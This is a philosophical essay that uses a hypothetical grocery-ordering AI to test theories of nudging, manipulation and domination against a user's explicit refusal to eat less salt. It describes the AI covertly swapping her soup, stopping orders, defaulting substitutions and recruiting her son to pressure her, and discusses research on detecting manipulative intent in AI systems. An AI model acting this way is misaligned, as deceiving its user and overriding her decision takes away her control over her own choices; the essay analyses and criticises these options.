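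Carolyn couldn't give the children what they would choose "on their own", because their choices depended on how she displayed the food. But Ruth's AI has her past orders and her explicit answer to guide it. If a product becomes unavailable, the AI can leave the line blank and ask her what she wants. Hausman and Welch note that requiring a choice can counteract people's lapses without pushing them towards one option.

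### Easy resistance and the watchful person

Defenders of nudging have tried to specify more precisely which influences leave people free. On Saghai's account, an influence does so only if it preserves or adds to the person's options and she can easily resist it, meaning that she could effortlessly oppose the pressure to do something she did not want to do. She must have the capacity to notice the pressure and to inhibit the response it triggers, and nothing in the situation may significantly undermine her ability to do either with relatively little effort. Time pressure, fatigue, distraction and deception can all undermine that ability. Saghai calls an influence a "behavioural prod" if it relies on the same quick thinking as a nudge and leaves her options intact, but is not easy to resist.

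DEFAULT passes if the AI shows Ruth a clear order when she has time to read it. If the AI waits until she is tired and in a hurry, the same default becomes a prod. Saghai judges policies by how an average person would respond, but an AI that knows Ruth's habits can judge whether she will find the default easy to resist.

Ruth's refusal makes DEFAULT objectionable, but it also helps DEFAULT pass the test. Saghai distinguishes influences that counter what a person wants, those that help her do what she already wants, and those that shape a preference she never had. A nudge that counters her aims is more likely to catch her attention, because what she is about to do conflicts with them. In *The concept of nudge and its moral significance* (2013), a reply to critics, Saghai describes this as recognising and then resolving a conflict of goals, and says that such nudges are often easy to resist.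 So Ruth, having firmly refused low-salt food, is more likely to notice the low-salt basket than someone who has never thought about salt.

Bovens requires that a watchful person could in principle detect each individual nudge and the intention behind it. Disclosing the type of influence is not enough. If a government announced that it used subliminal images in its health campaigns, people would still be unable to notice any particular image. He doesn't require a sign explaining why fruit is placed where it is, since these techniques work best when people are unaware of them. Hansen's closely related standard, in *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation*, is that those affected must be able to work out who designed the nudge, what it is for and how it works.

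The two tests can give different results. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that people may be able to resist a nudge that is not transparent. For example, Ruth might habitually remove any unfamiliar soup without suspecting that the AI had put it there to change her diet.

A weekly default can be visible and easy to reverse, and so pass both tests, but still defeat Ruth's refusal because the AI can try again every week and she has to catch it every time. Suppose the AI labels every low-salt item, says why it chose it, and lets her restore her usual goods with one tap. If she catches the change nine weeks out of ten, she will still receive about five low-salt orders over a year. Her chance of avoiding them altogether is less than half a per cent, assuming each week is independent.

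One could repair the tests by applying them to the whole series of defaults and asking whether Ruth can easily stop them for good, perhaps with a setting marked "never suggest this". But she has already told the AI to stop, and if it would obey the setting, it should also obey what she said. Rules against repeated requests have the same advantage of covering the whole series, not just the latest request.

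Bovens's test also assumes that a person who detects a nudge can do something about it. His watchful citizen can blow the whistle when the government oversteps its mandate. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* likewise defends government nudging provided it stays under democratic control. Ruth can complain only to the AI that already ignored her or to the company that sells it.

Neither Bovens nor Saghai thinks passing the test is enough. Bovens also cares whether a nudge fits the person's overall preferences and whether she chose to expose herself to it, and both count against DEFAULT. Saghai says that even an easily resistible influence can be wrong, for instance because the influencer has no business interacting with the person on those terms. Wertheimer, in *Should ‘nudge’ be salvaged?* (2013), therefore doubts that the definition does much to separate permissible influences from impermissible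 ones.

Saghai even allows public health authorities to use more controlling methods on everyday choices that matter little to the overall shape of a person's life, and Ruth's choice of soup may well be one. But that argument is about public authorities with a legitimate public goal, and an AI that Ruth uses to order her own groceries has no comparable role.

### Nudging and informed consent

Doctors face a version of this problem whenever they ask a patient to agree to treatment. Gelfand's *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge* describes a physician who can say either that surgery succeeds 85 per cent of the time or that it fails 15 per cent of the time. The facts are the same, but patients are more likely to agree when they hear the success rate. She might also wear surgical scrubs instead of a white coat because she believes this will make the patient more willing.

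Shlomo Cohen began the systematic discussion with *Nudging and Informed Consent* (2013). He concedes that a nudge can improperly exploit a patient's cognitive weaknesses, but defends nudging in many other conditions. He thinks it could ease the conflict between doing what is best for patients and respecting their autonomy. Brooks (2013), in *Should we nudge informed consent?*, wants a stronger defence. Since patients always choose in some context, Brooks thinks doctors should ask only how best to nudge them.

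Gelfand also sets out two opposing views. Eric Chwang argues that nudging may invalidate consent because it fails to respect autonomy in much the same way as taking consent from an ignorant patient. William Simkulet argues that consent requires truth-telling, and that nudging is incompatible with it because nudging is "bullshitting" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without concern for the truth. Gelfand replies that nudging need not be bullshitting and that even a lie need not invalidate consent. He imagines a doctor who exaggerates the side effects of chemotherapy to get a distracted patient's attention, then gives the correct figures before the patient decides.

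The reply seems right about that patient, because the correction came before his decision. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) likewise argues that a nudged person can reason well, since many mental shortcuts are good rules to reason with, such as doing nothing when you don't know enough to make an informed choice. But Parmer adds that a designer can exploit good reasoning for their own ends. If Ruth sensibly leaves unfamiliar settings alone, an AI that controls those settings can use her caution to change her diet.

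Others would limit or exclude nudging in the clinic. In *Doctors, Patients, and Nudging in the Clinical Context*, Ploug and Holm find that three existing positions fail to protect patients' autonomy. They propose that nudging and informed consent belong in different domains of interaction. *A Republican Argument Against Nudging and Informed Consent* (2018) objects that nudging puts physicians in a position to dominate patients.

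Suppose a patient refuses an operation after hearing that it has a 15 per cent failure rate. The next day the surgeon mentions only the 85 per cent success rate, and the patient agrees. The inevitability argument partly defends the surgeon, because she had to describe the odds somehow. But she didn't have to drop the figure that had led him to refuse. If she gives him both figures and says that she is asking again, his "yes" is much better evidence that he has changed his mind.

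Even the surgeon's one-sided approach ends with the patient agreeing to an operation. DEFAULT works without Ruth's agreement to the changes, because she only has to approve a basket without noticing them. A defence of nudging patients towards consent therefore doesn't extend to replacing her groceries without her consent.

### Which of Ruth's six responses are nudges

The table assumes that Ruth has refused to eat less salt, no matter how good the food is. "Watchful" means she checks what arrives and what the AI shows her.

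| Response | Is it a nudge? | Could she easily resist it? | Could a watchful Ruth detect it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFFER | Only if the presentation does most of the work | Yes | Yes, if the AI labels the dish | Acceptable with a label |
| DEFAULT | Yes | Yes, if she has time and energy | Yes | Passes the tests but lacks a justification |
| SUBSTITUTION | No | No, because she doesn't know of it | She could find a different soup, but not the reason for it | Unacceptable |
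| REMOVAL | No | She must shop elsewhere | Yes | The defences of nudging don't cover it |
| RECRUITMENT | No, if her son presses her | Often not | She sees her son's pressure, perhaps not the AI's part in it | Unacceptable if he presses her |
| FORBEARANCE | No | There is nothing to resist | There is nothing to detect | Acceptable |

OFFER resembles a case that Hausman and Welch find easy, in which an employer sets up a voluntary retirement plan. The plan works mainly by adding an option, and the employees decide whether they want it. A labelled dish likewise gives Ruth another option and leaves the decision to her. If the AI puts the dish first every night with the best photograph, her choice starts to depend on the presentation, and OFFER has most of the faults of DEFAULT.

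SUBSTITUTION changes what Ruth gets without changing how her options appear to her. She may see from the label on the tin that the soup is different, but she could easily put that down to a supply problem. Saghai discusses an experiment in which researchers gave people false memories of having loved asparagus as children, and concludes that deception of this kind is not a nudge even though it makes people want a healthy food. The swap is also deceptive, and it doesn't need to change what Ruth wants.

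REMOVAL takes away Ruth's option of ordering salty food through the AI, so it is closer to the junk-food ban than to the fruit at eye level. Hausman and Welch think that shaping people's choices can be more insidious than constraining them openly, because a driver who obeys a seat-belt law knows what the law is making him do. REMOVAL is also open, and in that respect it is better than a default that relies on Ruth's inattention, although it restricts her more.

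Thaler and Sunstein joke that a nudge should not be confused with a "noodge", a Yiddish-derived word for a persistent nag. In RECRUITMENT, the AI turns Ruth's son into a noodge by asking him to press her. If he only gives her his reasons, Saghai would call it rational persuasion, which leaves the decision with her. But saying no to a son who presses her every Sunday can be harder than unticking a box.

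FORBEARANCE still leaves Ruth with a shopping list, and the way its items are arranged will influence her. But Saghai holds that nudging is intentional, so an AI that lists her usual goods because she ordered them is not nudging her towards salt.

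## Whether changing only the situation can be manipulation

When Ruth's AI swaps her soup or stops ordering it, it doesn't try to change her mind about salt. Philosophers disagree about whether that could be manipulation. Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". If he is right, an AI that changes only someone's situation never manipulates them. But Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in their 1986 history of informed consent, count altering someone's options as one form of manipulation.

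### Tricks and traps

One of the oldest examples in this debate involves a refusal. It comes from a 1978 paper by Joel Rudinow, quoted in Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021). Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith replies that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later, the police bring him in after talking him down and suggest keeping him overnight, and the clinic admits him. Smith fooled the police but not the admitting officer, who had heard the plan in advance but had no workable way to keep refusing. Noggle calls Smith's treatment of the police psychological manipulation and his treatment of the admitting officer situational manipulation.

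The political scientist William Riker wrote a book in 1986 about situational manipulation, which he called "heresthetic" and described as "structuring the world so you can win". In one of his cases, the chair of an aviation club arranges a series of votes on which planes to lease so that his own favourite will do well. Riker saw nothing wrong with this, since no order of votes would have been neutral and he thought it odd to require a man to act against himself. Defenders of nudging argue similarly that some arrangement is inevitable. Noggle replies that even if there is no uniquely correct map of electoral districts, a map that disenfranchises a group of voters is less legitimate than one that represents them fairly.

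Some situational changes work by giving people a reason to decide differently, as Smith's did. Others change the result while everyone decides as before. A party that redraws the districts in its own favour can win more seats even if people vote as they would have anyway. REMOVAL works by changing Ruth's decision, because she may conclude that a separate trip for soup isn't worth the trouble. SUBSTITUTION is more like the redrawn districts, because Ruth orders, heats and eats her soup as she always has but takes in less salt.

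Noggle suspects that situational and psychological manipulation may be quite different things that happen to share a name. He compares them to a trap and a trick. A trap closes options that were open but doesn't interfere with how a person decides. A trick gets her to choose one option by damaging how she decides, without closing any options. Noggle (1996) drew a similar line earlier in *Manipulative Actions*, where he prefers the word "maneuvering" for changes to a person's circumstances and says it differs from psychological manipulation roughly as herding sheep differs from riding a horse.

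The distinction is hard to apply. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife of adultery. He only moves an object, but he does so to change what Othello believes. Threatening to end a friendship changes the other person's options, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it seems to interfere with her psychology at least as directly as Iago's trick does. So the fact that the AI changed only the groceries is no defence of SUBSTITUTION. Like the handkerchief, the low-salt tin in the usual place leads Ruth to a false conclusion.

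### Hidden influence and faulty beliefs

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes them, and the person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. Like Raz, they think that a manipulated person is not constrained. Their account works best for influences that people discover afterwards, when they feel "played". Ruth would probably feel this way if she learned in June that her soup had changed in March. They also find it plausible that putting healthier food at eye level is manipulative, because it is meant to work outside people's awareness. By the same reasoning, DEFAULT is manipulative if it depends on Ruth not looking.

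Open guilt trips are the main difficulty for the view that manipulation must be hidden. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous, and he spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear. Janice may see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator usually tried to hide his strategy and failed. This is implausible in Janice's case, because her father makes no effort to hide anything.

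Klenk also objects that, on this definition, whether someone was manipulated depends on whether they noticed. If Ruth happened to read the tin, the AI would not have manipulated her. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this, because they treat the attempt to hide an influence as central and say only that the attempt fails once the target sees through it. But this doesn't address Klenk's practical worry that, if alert users can't be manipulated, governments may find it easier to educate users than to restrain companies.

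A different approach puts the fault in what the target comes to think or feel. In his 1996 paper, Noggle describes belief, desire and emotion as three "levers", each with its own ideals. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the relevant ones; desires should fit what she thinks she has reason to do; emotions should suit the facts. To manipulate someone is to try to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting. This covers lying, temptation and some sulking. In Noggle's example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and on Gretel's turn Hansel sulks so that she will give his wishes more weight than they deserve.

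SUBSTITUTION fits this account very well, because it depends on Ruth's false belief about what is in her bowl. Barnhill's version also requires the target to fall short in a way that is typically, or probably in this case, against her interests. SUBSTITUTION meets this condition even though the new soup is better for Ruth's heart, because being wrong about what one is eating is typically against a person's interests. The AI therefore can't use the health benefit as a defence, even if the false belief does Ruth no harm this time.

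Philosophers who take this approach disagree about who decides what counts as a fault. Suppose the AI sincerely but wrongly believes that one bowl of salty soup could kill Ruth, and it terrifies her. The AI has manipulated her if the facts are the standard, but not if the standard is the influencer's own view, because the AI thinks her terror is appropriate. The account is also hard to apply to nagging and peer pressure, which can work on someone whose beliefs are all true and whose feelings are reasonable.

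### Pressure and indifference

Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a patient who isn't convinced that he should take a drug. He agrees to take it because his doctor has made it clear that she will be upset if he doesn't, and he wants to stay on good terms with her. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that influence becomes manipulative when its main aim is to get someone's assent by putting pressure on exploitable parts of her motivation, rather than to convince her in good faith. They call it coercion when the incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist.

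This describes RECRUITMENT well. Ruth may know all the facts about salt and what her son is doing, and still give way because Sunday lunch has become unpleasant. Most philosophers who write about pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation, so SUBSTITUTION may still be manipulation even though it involves no pressure.

REMOVAL puts some pressure on Ruth too, since she must now buy her own soup. Rudinow thought pressure was manipulative only when someone aimed it at a supposed weakness that would leave the target unable to resist. Having to walk to the shop doesn't ordinarily meet that condition. But if the AI knows that Ruth can't carry heavy bags, or that she dreads crowded shops, and counts on that, REMOVAL would be manipulation on Rudinow's account.

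Klenk wants one test for both hidden and open cases. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if and only if:

1. he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method; and
2. he disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Roughly, the manipulator would have chosen the method even if it showed his target none of her reasons. Klenk first called this carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he later renamed it indifference because "careless" suggested someone lazy rather than a clever schemer who plans every step.

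Under Klenk's test, whether Janice's father manipulates her depends on whether he cares about showing her the dangers of New York or only about keeping her at home. Ruth's AI is easier to judge, because it chooses DEFAULT, SUBSTITUTION and REMOVAL to reduce the salt she eats and would choose them even if they taught her nothing about salt. The test therefore counts all three as manipulation, even REMOVAL, which is neither hidden nor based on a false belief. The drawback is that the test also covers many other cases, including parents who steer small children without explaining why. Klenk accepts this and suspects that manipulation in his sense is often permissible, so proving that Ruth's AI manipulated her would not show that it did anything wrong.

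### Three accounts from 2025

Robert Noggle has since tried to unite trickery and pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his "Mistake Account" of 2025 holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, while pressure induces akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. On this account, whether RECRUITMENT is manipulation depends on why Ruth gives in. If she still thinks she should hold out but can't face another argument, her choice is akratic. If she decides that peace with her son matters more than soup, she may be right, and then it is hard to find a mistake, even though the AI put her in that position. Shlomo Cohen questions whether pressure works through akrasia. He also doubts that the badness of mistakes can explain why manipulation is wrong, since people often experience manipulation as a violation.

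Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Ruth may have every reason to eat low-salt soup, as the AI will say, but under SUBSTITUTION she eats it for the wrong reason, because she thinks it is something else. Renzo also rejects the excuse that the manipulator is serving the other person's good, since he is still imposing an end on her. Accounts like his face the difficulty that "reasons" can mean several things. SUBSTITUTION leads Ruth away from what she has reason to eat by her own standards, but towards it by her doctor's.

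Renzo's account gives less reason to object to REMOVAL, because Ruth knows that the AI has stopped ordering salty food and can respond sensibly by shopping elsewhere.

Cohen thinks that the search for a definition of manipulation has failed. In *Manipulation* (2025), he treats it as a cluster concept, meaning that no single criterion is necessary. The metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism unites the cases. An influence resembles the clear cases more closely if it gets into the target's head, exploits her vulnerabilities, lacks transparency, has effects she doesn't want or departs from what people would expect in the situation. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), his long list of ways to manipulate includes changing which options are available, so he sides with Faden, Beauchamp and King against Raz.

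SUBSTITUTION is secret, unwanted and unexpected, though it hardly needs to affect Ruth's thinking. REMOVAL is unwanted and unexpected but completely open, so it lies in the middle. This is a plausible description of how people use the word "manipulation", but it gives little guidance about the middle cases. Cohen doesn't think that calling an act manipulation does much to settle whether it is wrong. He argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, because it includes many of the small tactful influences that make social life easier.

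### Where manipulation and circumvention come apart

The table compares the four older tests with the question of whether the AI has got around Ruth's "no". The comparison applies if she has refused to eat less salt, however good the food is, and hasn't changed her mind.

| Response | Hidden influence? | Faulty belief or feeling? | Pressure? | Indifferent to showing her reasons? | Circumvents her refusal? |
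|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFFER, with a label | No | No | No | No, if the label is there to inform her | No |
| DEFAULT | If it relies on her not looking | Only if it misleads her about the basket | No | Yes | Yes, when it works |
| SUBSTITUTION | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| REMOVAL | No | No | A little | Yes | Yes, if she gives up salty food as a result |
| RECRUITMENT | If the AI hides its part | If her son makes her feel undue guilt | Yes | Yes, if any pressure will do | Yes, if she gives way unpersuaded |
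| FORBEARANCE | No | No | No | No | No |

REMOVAL is the clearest case of circumvention that most accounts would not call manipulation. Ruth knows what the AI has done and why, and she can think about it as clearly as before. She eats less salt only because the assistant she relies on for her shopping will no longer buy what she wants. The admitting officer at Rudinow's clinic was in a similar position, since Smith announced how he would get past the officer's refusal before he did it.

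Manipulation can also support a refusal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her to keep her from doing so. Honest help would have been better, but Irving does not circumvent her "no" to her partner. Manipulation and circumvention can overlap, as in SUBSTITUTION, but neither implies the other.

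Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, proposes defining manipulation from the victim's side, so that a person's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. Klenk asks whether underpasses manipulated certain classes of people who could not reach the beach because builders had made the underpasses low. If Ruth has a right that her AI respect her refusal, her diet after REMOVAL might count as manipulated on this account. But one would first have to show that the AI had wronged her, so the manipulation could not be what made REMOVAL wrong.

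Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation in general, when it is wrong, is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Critics question whether every case involves such a right, but Ruth's has an obvious candidate, which is her right to make her own decision. Her complaint about REMOVAL is that the AI took over that decision, and she can make this complaint without knowing how to define manipulation.

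### Too much honest argument

In *Manipulativeness*, Marcia Baron (2003) treats being manipulative as a vice of character in Aristotle's sense, one of two extremes with a virtue between them. The manipulative person goes wrong about how much, how, when and for what ends to influence others. The opposite vice is holding back when one should speak, for example by letting a drunk friend drive home. A household AI could have that fault too if it respected Ruth's refusal too broadly, keeping an alarming blood pressure reading from her merely because she had once refused to eat less salt.

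Someone can try too hard to influence another person without tricking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who keeps offering rational arguments to someone who has the right to decide for herself and has made clear that she doesn't want to hear them. This seems excessive but not manipulative, which is a problem for defining manipulation as Baron's vice. Suppose the AI reads Ruth an accurate summary of a new study on salt every morning at breakfast. Whether the first summary already ignores her "no" depends on what she refused. But if she says yes on the thirtieth morning so that she can eat in peace, the AI has worn her down, and her "yes" is poor evidence that she was persuaded.

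Even good arguments can be manipulative when the speaker has another motive. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, discuss Moti Gorin's example of a politician who doesn't care about the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it because she wants their votes. Cohen agrees that such cases exist but shows that a hidden motive isn't always enough. David truthfully tells Dina that a party will be full of people who could help her career, but he is really hoping that she will bring her friend. His hope would hardly matter if Dina had asked him whether to go, but he would look manipulative if he had sought her out knowing that she was attracted to him.

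If the developer of Ruth's AI earned a commission on low-salt soup, it would likewise be much less troubling for the AI to answer a question from her accurately than to volunteer the same facts the week after she said no.

### What an AI intends

Most accounts of manipulation require some kind of intention. Jongepier and Klenk report Baron's point that it would be odd to apologise for manipulating someone and add that one never meant to. But she thinks it is enough that a person aims to get someone else to do what he wants and is reckless about how, even if he doesn't realise it. The Oberlin Review's *Philosophy professor sparks discourse over art as manipulation* quotes her on people who may not know how hard they are making it for someone to say no, but who "are setting things up".

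An algorithm might test many versions of a website and keep whichever makes people stay longest. It could easily end up with a design that would be manipulative if a person had chosen it deliberately, but no person did, and it is unclear whether the algorithm intends anything.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks manipulation into four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. To find incentives, researchers can draw a diagram of the system's decisions, what they affect and the reward. If a path runs from a decision to the reward through Ruth's behaviour, the system has an incentive to change her behaviour. An AI trained to reduce the salt its customers eat has this kind of incentive. An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary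 for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on its incentive, and a language model can pick up manipulative habits without one by imitating text from the internet.

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean that a system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. They do not claim that the system has a mind. One test they discuss is to change what an action achieves and see whether the system adapts. Suppose Ruth starts adding salt to the substituted soup, so the swap no longer lowers her salt intake. An AI that only had a habit of swapping soups would keep swapping them. If it wrote to her son instead, that would be evidence that it had been planning to reduce her salt intake all along.

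Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Asking her does not measure this reliably, because the question may prompt a yes and she may be wrong about how the system works. One proposed measure of harm is whether she would have been better off if the system had not acted. If only her health counts, SUBSTITUTION may be harmless by this measure. Carroll and colleagues point out that the loss of autonomy could still count as a harm, even when the result is good for her. REMOVAL could involve an incentive and an intent without any covertness, so a developer who looked only for hidden influence would miss it.

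Later work has clarified the options for dealing with intent but has not settled on one. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several. One could drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and conclude that such systems don't manipulate. One could also say that they manipulate in a looser sense, apply Klenk's test of whether the system operates without concern for showing people their reasons, or trace the fault to a designer who didn't take enough care to prevent it. The blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests looking at influence that is non-accidental, whether or not anyone intended it. That seems a sensible standard for a household AI. It would cover an AI that regularly reduces the salt eaten by customers who refused to eat less, even if nobody can find a plan behind the pattern.

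Circumvention is easier to check for than manipulation, because a developer can compare what Ruth refused with what the AI changed and what she then ate, without first deciding whether the system has intentions. Evidence of planning would still be useful, because an AI pursuing a goal is likely to try another way around her refusal when the developer blocks one.

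## The power to rearrange someone's surroundings

In a week when Ruth's AI leaves her grocery order alone, she gets her usual soup, and there is no change to compare with her refusal. But the AI could have swapped the soup, and it could do so next week. On one old view of freedom, the AI's power to make that swap is enough to make her unfree.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed this view, which goes back to the Roman republic. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he holds that you are unfree in a choice to the extent that someone else can interfere with it more or less at will and you do not control that power, even if they never use it. The Romans thought a slave with a kindly master was still unfree, because he did as he liked only as long as his master let him. Pettit calls this relation domination, or alien control, and sees it today where the law lets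 an employer fire a worker at will.

Isaiah Berlin compared a person's options to doors, and held that she is free only if they are all open, including the ones she doesn't mean to use. Otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit agrees, but adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut the doors. So even if Ruth comes to prefer low-salt soup after REMOVAL, the AI has still closed a door, and under FORBEARANCE it may still have the power to close one.

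### Three ways to interfere with an option

According to Pettit, you can interfere with someone's option by removing it, replacing it or misrepresenting it. You replace an option when you attach a drawback the person cares about. If every salty item needs two extra confirmations, Ruth can only order soup with a nuisance attached, which Pettit would count as a different option. RECRUITMENT also replaces her option, since the soup now comes with a lecture from her son. SUBSTITUTION misrepresents what is in the tin. REMOVAL takes away the option of ordering salty soup through the AI and leaves her with the harder one of fetching it herself.

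An offer that Ruth can turn down only adds an option, so OFFER doesn't interfere. But Pettit says an offer she can't refuse reduces her freedom as a penalty would, even if she welcomes it. A discount on low-salt soup is harmless if she can ignore it, but not if the AI accepts it for her and changes the order. DEFAULT is harder to classify. It replaces her option if she minds the extra tap, and misrepresents it if she reasonably assumes the basket holds her usual goods.

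Only an agent can dominate. If a flood closes the soup factory, Ruth can't have her soup, but nobody has gained power over her. Misfortunes such as illness and poverty, which are Pettit's examples, can still expose people to domination. REMOVAL would matter little to a woman who passes three shops on her way home, but if Ruth can't carry shopping, the same announcement gives the AI a good deal of control over her diet.

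### The key to the cabinet

Interference without domination is also possible. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt, 2017) retells Pettit's example of someone who wants to eat less sugar and gives his partner the key to his candy cabinet. He can get the key back on 24 hours' notice. When he asks for candy that evening and she keeps the cabinet locked, she interferes with his choice but does not dominate him, because she is acting on terms that he set and can end.

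The delay matters because it is long enough to outlast a craving and short enough to leave him in charge. If the notice period were a year, he would have very little control. If his partner could decide the next day that he wasn't ready to have the key back, she would dominate him, even though the cabinet would look the same.

Suppose Ruth had made a similar arrangement, asking the AI to keep crisps out of her order and to lift the ban a day after she told it to. If she demands crisps one evening, the AI may wait until the following evening, because she asked for that delay. It may not add conditions of its own, such as a talk about her blood pressure first. So even a plain "no" can take effect with a delay, if the person who says it arranged the delay. In the actual case, Ruth made no such arrangement.

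Control doesn't require constant attention. Pettit compares it to riding a horse. A rider can pull the reins, leave them slack while the horse goes where she wants, or let it wander because she doesn't care where it goes. She is in control in all three cases if the horse would respond when she pulled. Likewise, Ruth can let the AI fill her basket for months without checking it and still be in control, as long as the AI would obey her if she objected.

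### Agreeing once and staying in control

When Ruth set up her AI, she may have accepted terms that let it "adjust orders for wellbeing". That would be consent, but it wouldn't give her control. Schmidt points out that you can consent to someone's power and then lose all say over it, as the man with the sweet tooth would if he gave away the key for good.

In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019), Pettit discusses two ways citizens' consent might keep a state from dominating them. They might consent by entering an arrangement, or by staying in it when they could leave. The purest form of consent by entry would require every citizen to approve everything the state does, or at least every law. Pettit dismisses this as infeasible because it would give each citizen a veto.

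An assistant with one user can ask permission for each change, which would be impractical for a state with millions of citizens. The AI could ask Ruth before each substitution and do nothing until she answered. But she might soon approve everything without reading it, like the investor who paid for 72 eggs. A few standing instructions that the AI reliably obeys would probably give her more control than frequent requests for permission.

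Consent by staying is weaker still. Ruth can keep her soup if she stops using the AI, but she would lose all of its help and may lose years of saved orders and settings. Pettit calls an option with such losses attached a replacement. She also has no reason to leave over a SUBSTITUTION that she hasn't discovered.

### Schmidt's defence of government nudging

Critics have used the idea of alien control against nudging by governments. Hausman and Welch call shaping people's choices for their own benefit "alarmingly intrusive" to the extent that it reduces people's control over their own deliberation. They find open constraints, such as seat-belt laws, less insidious. Till Grüne-Yanoff draws on Pettit directly and argues that merely giving a government the mandate to nudge makes its citizens less free.

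Schmidt reconstructs the argument as follows. Power over people is alien control unless those people suitably control it, and they can control it only if they can see how the government uses it. Nudges are by their nature too hard to see, so the power to nudge is alien control. Schmidt thinks the usual defences of nudging, that people keep their options and that nudges help them get what they want, don't answer this argument, because a kindly master may allow his slave both.

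Schmidt instead denies that nudges are too hard to see. One worry is that a nudge would stop working if people noticed it. He imagines a restaurant that serves its burgers with salad by default. A customer who prefers fries recognises the health nudge and orders fries. The nudge has not failed if the restaurant meant to serve customers' own preferences, and a customer who agrees with the aim can keep the salad. If openness makes some nudges less effective, Schmidt would accept that.

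Like Bovens, Schmidt thinks that disclosing the general type of nudge is not enough to make nudges visible. But people can't be expected to notice every nudge, since an absent-minded person may miss one in plain sight. Building on Bovens's test of the watchful person, Schmidt says people must be able, with reasonable effort, to learn what kinds of nudge are in use, infer when they are facing one, and understand its purpose. He argues that we hold ordinary regulation to no higher standard. Few drivers know which safety rules shaped their car, but they could find out, and an opt-out pension is easier to understand than the European Union's farm policy.

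A master can announce his plans to a slave who can do nothing about them, so Schmidt requires democratic control as well as visibility. Besides elections, this means that courts and independent authorities must be able to check the government, and citizens' groups must be able to examine a policy and contest it after it begins. He adds that a government can let individuals choose which default will apply to them.

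### A company in place of a government

The first half of Schmidt's defence applies well to a household AI. The AI could keep a dated list of each change it makes to Ruth's order and the reason for it, so she wouldn't have to infer either.

The second half doesn't, because Ruth has no vote in the company that runs her AI, and no public body reviews its soup defaults. Schmidt concludes that companies' power to nudge is alien control when nobody contains it. His examples include health clubs that lock over-optimistic customers into bad contracts and internet firms that set lax privacy defaults. He wants democratic governments to contain this power by banning some private nudges, regulating others, or countering them with public nudges. Sometimes the threat of regulation may be enough.

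Schmidt gives three reasons to doubt that customers control companies by taking their business elsewhere, and all of them apply to Ruth. If she leaves, the company won't know whether she objected to the defaults or to the price. She may not have seen the nudge at all. And a nudge that works increases sales, so the market rewards it. If the company earns a commission on low-salt soup, any that Ruth buys without noticing will look like satisfied demand.

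But Schmidt gives another example that needs no vote, in which one person asks another to help him eat better by serving dinner on smaller plates and leaving fruit within reach. This isn't alien control, because the person who asked can call it off. A household AI could work the same way for Ruth. If it does as she says, she controls what goes into her basket without a vote.

She can't control the company by herself, and it can change the AI overnight for all its customers. That power needs a public check. Pettit thinks the law should protect people in vulnerable positions partly by giving them rights, as consumer law does, and partly by giving them ways to defend themselves, such as class actions. This may be hard to arrange. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that technology companies innovate too fast and operate in too many countries for existing state institutions to hold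 them to account.

The company could also let its users vote on how the AI behaves. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine whether giving affected people a say could justify the constraints that developers build into an AI. They point out that training a model on human ratings or a written list of principles doesn't make the result democratic, because either technique can build in constraints chosen by experts instead of the public. They also find it uncertain whether an AI's constraints can coerce its users and, if so, whether a democratic procedure would make the coercion legitimate.

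Suppose 80 per cent of customers voted for assistants that quietly cut salt. That might be a reason to cut it for customers who hadn't expressed a view. But Ruth had already decided about her own dinner, and this would give her only one vote among millions on it.

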